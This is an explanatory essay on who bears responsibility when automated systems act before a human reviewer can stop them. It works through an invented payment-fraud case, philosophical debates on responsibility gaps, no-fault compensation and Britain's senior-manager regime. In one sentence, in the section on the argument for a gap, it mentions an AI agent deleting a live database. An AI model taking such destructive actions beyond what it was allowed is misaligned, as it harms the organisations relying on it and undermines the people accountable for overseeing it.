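A small change would bring the case under Article 22. Suppose the software had frozen a customer's bank account 8 seconds after flagging her for fraud, and the officer had tried to stop it at 11 seconds. The freeze would be a solely automated decision with a serious effect on her. If the software had relied on another company's fraud score, and the firm almost always froze accounts with high scores, the scoring company would probably have made a decision about her as well.

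No single kind of evidence is enough. The duty officer had information about the fault and formal authority to hold a batch, but no time to use either. A reviewer with an hour for each case is no better able to prevent an error if the screen shows only the software's conclusion.

The rate at which reviewers reject the software's output is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to misread. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends monitoring it, but only as a starting point. A low rate may mean only that the software is rarely wrong, so the authority also suggests feeding reviewers deliberately false outputs to see whether they notice. Late clicks can make the rate misleadingly high. If officers press Hold on 2% of batches but always too late, the log shows a 2% rejection rate even though they have not changed any results. An investigator should count only the holds that took effect.

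### Who made the earlier decision

These rules can attribute a decision to an organisation instead of a person, but they do little to settle who inside the organisation is responsible. The CJEU treated SCHUFA as a single decision-maker and had no reason to ask who chose the factors in the score. The GDPR places the duties on the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. In the payment case that would normally be the firm, so the responsibility of the committee, the head of payments and the operations manager has to be judged separately.

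*Quoine* offers a test that seems more precise, the programmer's knowledge, and it was easy to apply there because the man who wrote B2C2's program was also one of its directors, so his knowledge was plainly the company's. It is harder to apply in most firms, where one person writes the code, another chooses the settings and a third knows about the risks. The court also stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. It left open whose knowledge would count for a system that learns and behaves in ways its programmers did not specify.

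Organisations may also respond by making the human step look better without letting it affect decisions. After the Amsterdam ruling, a platform could add a five-minute interview before every dismissal and still dismiss everyone the software selects. The interviewer would then be even more likely to get the blame. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that responsibility should not rest on the reviewer alone, and suggests asking whether the organisation takes responsibility for wrong decisions. A regulator can test whether the interviews affect decisions by asking for cases in which one changed the outcome.

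## Whether some responsibility belongs to no one

An investigator may examine everyone from the operator to the organisation and still find nobody who deserves blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it. The idea appeals to anyone who would otherwise be blamed, so an investigator needs to know how the argument works and when it applies.

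### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised the problem for machines that keep learning while in use. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons that choose their own targets. Their reasoning has roughly the same structure:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently control or foresee some of what these machines do.
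3. When such a machine does serious harm, someone ought to be to blame.

The first two premises imply that nobody deserves blame, while the third implies that someone should.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed its own settings since installation. The software learns by trial and error, so nobody could have removed every error beforehand.

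Matthias offers less support for the third premise. In another example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm when it falls into a hole. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so the technician, like the duty officer, cannot act in time. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents. If we can accept this, we need a reason to think someone should be blamed for the same fall when the vehicle has learned to steer itself.

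Sparrow gives such a reason in the case of war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In his view, respect for enemies requires that someone be responsible for killing them, and their relatives are entitled to know who and why. But the programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, the commander did not control the aircraft's choice, and nobody can punish the aircraft because it cannot suffer. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war leave nobody responsible, but he objects to using a weapon that typically has this result.

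### What a late click adds to the argument

A late click supports the second premise only for the operator. The duty officer could not control whether the batch left, but the vendor could have chosen a longer window and the committee could have rejected the system. Both could also have foreseen the problem, because the countdown was fixed and would have released the batch at 8 s every night.

A system can be too fast to stop and still be entirely predictable. Matthias lists high speed as one reason people cannot supervise some machines, but someone who knows this can still limit what the machine may do or decide not to use it. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly disclosing their dangers.

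Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but that combat would eventually leave too little time for a person to decide. He expected armies to face strong pressure to give up human approval then. The payments firm kept a human step that had never left enough time to decide, a case Sparrow did not discuss.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) give three causes for an accountability gap around AI agents: speed, the lack of a single person who controls the whole chain of events, and existing law and ethics that do not fit such systems. They describe the resulting failure as "everyone's and no one's". But they also point out that when an agent deletes a live database, people have defined its permissions and authorised its use, and that calling the agent "autonomous" hides those decisions. This point is more useful for late clicks. If a report says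 that an agent acted before anyone could respond, the investigator should ask who allowed it to act without waiting.

Someone can be responsible even if the investigator can't identify them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame, even if nobody ever finds them. Similarly, if the vendor has lost the records of who chose the 8 s window, the investigator should report that the person is unknown, not that nobody was responsible.

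### Denying that there is a gap

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) rejects the idea that technology creates responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises Tigard's argument as two possibilities, neither of which leaves a gap. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible.

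The second half of this argument is too quick. A demand for someone to be responsible may be reasonable even if nobody can meet it, just as a patient still needs a kidney when there is no donor. Sparrow treats the lack of a responsible person as a reason not to use the weapon in the first place, so showing that it makes no sense to look for a culprit afterwards does not answer him.

The philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that our everyday ideas about responsibility are adequate for new machines. These ideas are hard to apply to learning software because they depend on what a careful person would have foreseen, but don't specify how much care such software requires. This difficulty hardly helps the payments firm, because existing standards of care were enough to show that its window was too short.

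*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) also places responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". It compares AI with older ideas of artificial servants, such as the Golem of Jewish legend, which also acted on authority people gave them. The comparison is a good reason to look for whoever delegated the task, but a person can delegate carefully and still get a bad result.

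### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the term "responsibility gap" covers several problems. The examples in the last column apply their distinctions to automated payments.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took proper care, but the money was still lost |
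| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | An officer cannot tell a colleague why the software flagged a batch |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their actions to citizens | A benefits office cannot explain why a contractor's software stopped a payment |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Engineers never consider how long an officer needs to respond |

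Only the first of the four is a gap in Matthias's sense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think all four matter, although they accept that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable. Separating them helps because they need different remedies. Software that explains its alerts clearly could help an officer answer a colleague's question, but it would not give an officer with 4.5 seconds enough time to act.

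Engineers who should have considered response times but did not are negligent, and calling their omission a "gap" may suggest that nobody was at fault. The label does no harm when the aim is to prevent future failures, but an investigator judging a past one should call the omission neglect.

### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having, but only for what he calls tragic choices, where two moral duties conflict, neither outweighs the other, and any decision leaves something wrong. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may face such a choice. Whoever decides may suffer guilt, and others may blame them unfairly. A machine could decide without suffering, but Danaher thinks we would gain the full benefit only if we stopped looking for a person to hold responsible for the result.

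The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for allocating resources themselves, it is hard to see why letting software do it should make them less responsible. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be entirely justified even when the choice has no good answer, and that nobody should have been blamed for a tragic choice anyway. This reply is plausible for the ventilator case, but only if the managers chose reliable software and the choice really was tragic. Danaher accepts that people could misuse the argument to avoid responsibility, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice.

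The vendor and the committee cannot use this defence. Giving the officer enough time might have slowed payments and cost money, but it would not have required anyone to break a serious moral duty. A late click also defeats the purpose of Danaher's proposal, because it leaves a person to feel guilty and take the blame for a choice the machine has already made. If a hospital wants to spare its doctors a tragic choice, it should not ask one of them to approve the result after the software has acted on it.

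### A harder payment case

To test whether a real gap in responsibility can remain, suppose everyone in the payment case had done their job well. The software holds each flagged batch for 30 seconds after the alert appears, and all 59 people in a realistic trial responded within that time. The committee checked the figures, the officer has only one queue, and a supervisor reviews every late hold.

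The software also sends the bank an advance notice of each batch so the bank can have the money ready. The bank pays only when it receives an order, but it uses a learning program to sort incoming messages. One night the program mistakes a notice for an order. The officer presses Hold 9 seconds after the alert, with 21 seconds left on the screen, but the bank sent the 2.4 million euros before the alert appeared. Both companies had tested their software by the accepted methods of the time, and nobody had seen this failure before.

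The officer's click still came too late, although the officer could not have known that. An approval gate in the firm's software would not have helped either, because the money left before the software would have requested approval.

The investigator should first ask whether the accepted methods were good enough. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point to bridges, where society accepts that nobody is to blame for a collapse if the builders took every reasonable precaution. They think society can do the same for machines if the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people know what reasonable care means for bridges but are still arguing about it for AI. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that they met it when the public would expect more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report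 that courts, which have faced a similar problem with doctors, have become less willing to rely only on the medical profession's own opinion.

Suppose a day's testing with unusual notices would have revealed the defect in the bank's automated system, but the whole industry skipped such tests to save money. Then the bank met the standard of the time but may still be to blame, along with whoever set that standard. If even a much more careful bank would have missed the defect, nobody deserves blame for the loss, and the first two premises of the gap argument hold.

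The third premise is still doubtful. The client wants the money back, an explanation and some assurance that this will not happen again, and none of these requires someone to blame. This is harder to say to the families of the soldiers in Sparrow's example, but there the machine killed people deliberately, and a misread payment notice is much closer to an ordinary accident.

### What people can owe without being to blame

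Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm from AI usually leaves many people responsible, in the sense of answerable. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything right. Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The parents can reasonably ask the driver what happened, and it would be disrespectful for him to reply that it had nothing to do with him. A short answer may be enough, for example that he took care but could not prevent the death.

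In the harder payment case, the developers of the bank's program and the vendor's engineers who chose to send advance notices both contributed to the loss. They had duties to guard against wrongful payments, so they owe the client an answer. The officer had such a duty too, but did not contribute. Kiener presents having a duty and contributing as enough to make someone answerable, so the lack of a contribution does not strictly prove that the officer owes no answer. But Kiener also treats a person whose part never took effect as not answerable. The client can still ask the officer what was on the screen, as one would ask a witness.

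Some philosophers reject answerability without fault. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's accident does not reflect his. Even on that view, the engineers can explain why they sent advance notices, because they decided to send them.

Kiener admits that having so many answerable people creates a problem, since questioning all of them is impractical and picking out a few is unfair. One solution is for someone to come forward. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a virtue of accepting responsibility for more than one's faults, which she compares to generosity. The driver who shrugs off the child's death lacks this virtue. David Enoch goes further and argues that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but can and should make himself responsible by an act of will.

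Kiener had earlier applied this idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that people in a suitable position could take responsibility for the harm just by declaring it. One objection is that saying "I am responsible" cannot make it true. Kiener now gives a better answer, arguing that such people were already answerable. By coming forward, they let others hold them answerable without unfairly singling them out.

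*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues that computing professionals are morally required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. This seems right for the people who built the bank's program, because they can explain the error and correct it. It would be wrong for the firm to pressure its officer into volunteering to take responsibility, or to write into the officer's contract that whoever is on duty accepts responsibility for every payment. The officer would then take the blame for other people's decisions and appear to have done so voluntarily.

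In 2016, Luciano Floridi proposed a way to assign responsibility, without anyone having to volunteer for it, when many small actions cause harm but none is wrong by itself. By default, everyone who contributed is responsible for the whole result, whatever they knew or intended, and everyone knows this in advance. The failure here arose from how the vendor's and the bank's systems worked together, so both would have a reason to check that. The officer would bear no responsibility, having contributed nothing.

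The proposal would be unfair if it led to punishment, because a clerk who forwarded one harmless message would be as responsible as the bank. It is more reasonable if it instead requires those responsible to help repair the system. People must also know the rule beforehand, so an investigator cannot fairly introduce it after the loss.

### Compensation without fault

A client who gets a good explanation may still be missing 2.4 million euros. The firm may owe the money under its contract. Where no contract or liability rule covers a loss, a fund can pay without proof of fault. New Zealand has had such a scheme for personal injuries since 1974, and people whose injuries it covers generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. Danaher suggests using social insurance funds in a similar way when delegating a tragic choice to a machine causes serious, unexpected harm.

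Suppose 1,000 firms pay equal amounts into a fund to cover an expected two losses a year of 2.4 million euros each. Each firm pays 4,800 euros a year. A firm that doubles its own risk adds 4,800 euros to the expected total, but its own share of that increase is only 4.80 euros. The fund compensates the client, but the firm has almost no financial reason to be careful.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that paying victims without asking about fault can draw attention away from prevention, and that rich companies may simply pay rather than prevent harm. The fund could charge firms more if they have not tested their response times or have many late holds. It could also require an investigation before closing a claim, and recover the money from anyone found to have been careless. Otherwise the vendor in the original payment case could present its badly chosen window as an accident.

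If a new failure happens again at another bank a month later, the investigator has to ask whether the first bank and the vendor warned anyone. If they kept quiet to protect their reputations, they may be to blame for the second loss even though they were not to blame for the first.

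## Writing the allocation and assigning roles in advance

An investigator who has settled the timing, causes and duties still has to write down who is responsible, in a form that the people named can challenge. Porter and colleagues build every finding from three parts: the actor, the sense in which the actor is responsible, and the occurrence. The sentence "The duty officer was responsible for the payment" leaves out the sense and is vague about the occurrence, because "the payment" could mean the release of the batch, the failure to stop it or the loss of the money.

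### Writing a finding that others can check

Porter and colleagues sort occurrences into seven kinds: decisions, actions and omissions by software; decisions, actions and omissions by people or institutions; and consequences, such as a loss of money. They mark the three software kinds with an asterisk to distinguish them from what people do. The software's release of the batch is a software action. Software cannot bear blame or liability, so the investigator still has to link the release to the vendor's choice of an 8 s countdown and the committee's approval.

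The investigator first works out what caused the main occurrence, then adds each party's tasks and duties, and only then asks who meets the conditions for liability and for moral blame.

Porter and colleagues apply this to an invented collision at sea. An operator on shore is steering a crewless ship and sees that it is going to hit another vessel. The connection fails before the operator can change course, and the ship starts steering itself. Its badly maintained cameras are covered in salt, the software does not identify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to send a steering command, because sending one was impossible. Porter and colleagues add that if the operator could have warned the other crew, and had a duty to, responsibility for that failure must be judged separately.

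Separating the two omissions stops an excuse for one from covering the other. In the payment case, the officer could not stop the batch but could still phone the bank.

The method does not settle how much weight each party's contribution should have, and its diagrams show conclusions without the evidence for them. A written finding should therefore add the evidence, and say what new fact would change the conclusion. For example:

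> The duty officer is not to blame for the loss of 2.4 million euros. According to the workstation and server logs, corrected to one clock, the alert appeared at 3 s and a press had to come by 7.5 s to be useful, which left 4.5 s to respond. The fastest person in the trials took 6 s. The finding would change if trained people with orders to hold first and read afterwards could respond within 4.5 s.

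Anyone who disagrees can check the clock correction or run the new trial.

### The completed payment case

Suppose the vendor ran the trials and sent the firm the results. The head of payments included both the 6 s and the 4.5 s figures in the proposal but still called the officer a safeguard. If the committee had compared the two figures, it would have insisted on a long enough window. The money belonged to a client. The officer reported the late press and called the bank at once, but the bank could not return the money. The firm had appointed nobody to supervise the system.

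| Party | Causal part | What they knew | What they could have changed | Duty breached | What they now owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Set the 8 s countdown | Both figures | The countdown and the default | Sold Hold as a safeguard although its own trials showed that nobody could use it in time | An explanation, a longer window, a warning to other customers, and any compensation due under contract or law |
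| Head of payments | Proposed the system, which nobody else would have done | Both figures | The proposal | Called the officer a safeguard | Reasons for the proposal, and a correction to anyone who relied on it |
| Risk committee | Approved the system by five votes | Both figures | The approval and its conditions | Did not compare the figures | Each member's reasons, and a review of similar approvals |
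| Operations manager | None, because one queue would not have helped | The workload | Staffing, but not the countdown | Did not check that one officer could handle three queues, or that anyone was supervising | An explanation, and better staffing |
| Duty officer | None | What the alert said | Nothing after the alert | None | An account of what was on the screen |
| Company | Bought and ran the system | Both figures, through its committee | Its procedures, staffing and use of the system | Promised the client a check that could not work | Compensation, an explanation to the client, and a new approval procedure |

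The firm may criticise the operations manager's staffing but should not charge the manager with any of the 2.4 million. The lack of a supervisor might have contributed if there had been earlier late holds for a supervisor to find. An investigator would have to search the old logs for such holds before changing the manager's causal entry.

If one committee member had objected to the short window, the committee would need five rows instead of one.

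### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the head of payments had left the trial results out of the proposal. The committee's votes would still be a cause, and the members could still have rejected the system. But they would have known only that the officer had 4.5 s, so their breach would be failing to ask how long people needed, which is usually less serious than ignoring the answer. The head of payments would be more to blame, because withholding the results would itself be a cause of the loss. If the results had instead stayed in another department because no procedure sent them to the committee, the company's row would change most. The vendor's row would stay the same in both cases.

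If the officer had left the desk without permission, that would be the officer's breach, and the officer would have to explain it and face the usual penalty. The causal entry would still be "none", and nobody else's part in the loss would be any smaller. The firm might also have to say whether managers knew that officers left their desks, as Skyguide's managers knew about the controllers' long breaks.

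If the vendor had hidden a delay, the committee's blame would depend on which one. If the vendor had hidden the half-second before a hold works, the committee would have believed that the officer had 5 s, which is still less than 6 s, so its breach would be the same. If the vendor had hidden the 3 s before the alert appears, the committee would have believed that the officer had 7.5 s, which was enough for the fastest person. But the median was 9 s, so at least half of the people in the trials would still have been too slow. The members would be less to blame because they would have expected the officer to succeed sometimes, but they could not reasonably have relied on that.

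If the vendor hid the delay on purpose, its breach would become deception in either version. A cap on its liability might then fail. English law, for example, does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud.

### Assigning responsibility before an incident

Firms that leave these questions until after a loss can expect disagreement. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) lists the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board among the candidates for blame.

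Porter and colleagues say a fairly assigned role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. "Stop any faulty batch" is clear, but nobody could achieve it in 4.5 seconds. A person watching three queues also has conflicting duties whenever two alerts appear together.

Before launch, someone should sign a record showing that people can stop the action in time. The record should give the software version and settings, the number of people tested, every response time, the workload during the test and the last moment at which a stop worked. The signature should lapse when anyone changes the countdown, the alerts or the staffing. The system should not be able to start without a valid signature, and the person signing must be free to refuse. Otherwise, that person may sign after the launch or without reading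 the results.

The system also needs an owner with power over both staffing and time limits. In the payment case, the operations manager controlled staffing and the committee could set conditions on the window, but nobody could adjust both once the system was running. The owner should be able to suspend the system at once, see the timing logs and appoint a deputy for nights and holidays. The Executable Company points out that NIST, the American standards institute, similarly asks firms in its risk framework to empower and train accountable people as well as name them.

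The owner should choose what happens when nobody responds. For flagged payments, the safe default is to wait. Other systems, such as one that can shut a gas pipeline in winter, may do harm whether they act or wait. The owner then has to compare the two harms and record the reason for the choice.

If nobody can use a stop button in time and the firm will not lengthen the window, it should remove the button. A replacement labelled "Ask the bank to return this payment" would give the officer something useful to do. The firm can keep the stop button if it may still stop the next batch, as the Citigroup trader's cancellation stopped the sale of the remaining shares, or if some officers, say a fifth, could press it in time. But the firm should say exactly what the button can stop, and should not count it as a reliable safeguard or punish officers who are too late.

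Firms should also avoid presenting software as a colleague. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.

### Britain's regime for senior managers

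British banks have had to assign responsibility in advance since March 2016, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. In 2013 a parliamentary commission had complained that top bankers avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Each senior manager now needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. Banks must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. The regime later expanded to insurers and most investment firms, but most specialist payment companies remain outside it.

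To hold a named manager responsible when something goes wrong, the regulator has to show that the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that position. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but dropped that rule before it took effect.

The regulators have applied the regime to a failed computer project. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new IT system, and many customers could not use their accounts. The failures affected 5.2 million customers, and some waited over six months for normal service. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer,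 Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The fine was reduced from £116,600 because he settled, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Former TSB boss fined £81,000 over IT meltdown* (2023).

Abarca was responsible for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules and for its relationship with the supplier. City A.M.'s *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle* reports that the PRA found he had not ensured that TSB "itself obtained sufficient assurance" from the supplier before going ahead. He was at fault for how he prepared for the move, so the PRA did not need to ask who started it on the day. A similar rule would suit an owner at the payments firm who simply accepted the vendor's word that Hold worked.

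O'Connor, in *Chief information officer fined £81,620 for IT migration meltdown*, calls the fine a relatively rare action against an individual. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* describes it as the first fine the law firm knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. The regulators had already fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but under a rule that covers bank staff generally, not one written for senior managers.

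The small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that they have little to fear. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure and was about a six-hundredth of the bank's. The regime is therefore a useful model for writing down responsibilities, but weak evidence that doing so prevents failures.

### Whether to name one person

Some recent advice on AI goes further and recommends one named person for each decision. In September 2026 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats AI agents as autonomous decision-makers will fail. Of the 29 who replied, 72% agreed that it will, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Amit Shah, a software executive on the panel, said that calling agents autonomous allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary".

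In their article on the results, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe advise firms to "name a human accountable for every decision", because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. This is their own recommendation. The panel voted on whether to treat agents as autonomous, and someone can reject that without thinking that one person should answer for each decision.

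SmarterArticles objects that the named person may be an employee who approved a system they did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop. Some bank employees are already in a similar position when they have to defend loan decisions that software made. The same article by Renieris and her co-authors also recommends governing the whole system, including its developers and the company using it, so that responsibility "remains shared". SmarterArticles argues that the two recommendations are in tension, since a firm can name someone much more easily than it can share responsibility properly.

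Others reject a single owner. *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* (Minard and Mellendorf, 2026) argues that AI affects too many parts of a business for one person to own its risks, and that firms should distribute accountability explicitly and enforce it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* also criticises the search for a single culprit, and proposes mapping how a failure happened and sharing ownership across teams. CX Today's *AI Accountability*, by contrast, counts the lack of a single accountable executive among the common causes of failure. It argues that each handover between teams weakens ownership, so errors can spread before anyone with authority sees them.

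That argument is strong for late clicks, because one department may set the window while another sets the workload, and each may expect the other to notice that the officer has too little time. It supports giving one person the power to stop the system and the duty to explain it, but not all the blame. In the TSB case, the regulators fined Abarca for his own failure and fined the bank separately.

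Before naming someone as the system's owner, a firm can check whether that person could suspend the system immediately without permission, add a second officer within a week, and refuse to keep using the software unless the vendor gives officers more time to act. The duty officer could do none of these, and the operations manager could only add staff. The head of payments would be a suitable owner if the committee gave that person the power to suspend the system. The vendor should also name someone, because nobody at the firm can change the software's code.

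Even a powerful owner may need money that only the board can approve. If the owner asks for a longer window and the board refuses, the firm should record the request, the board's reasons and the names of the directors who refused.
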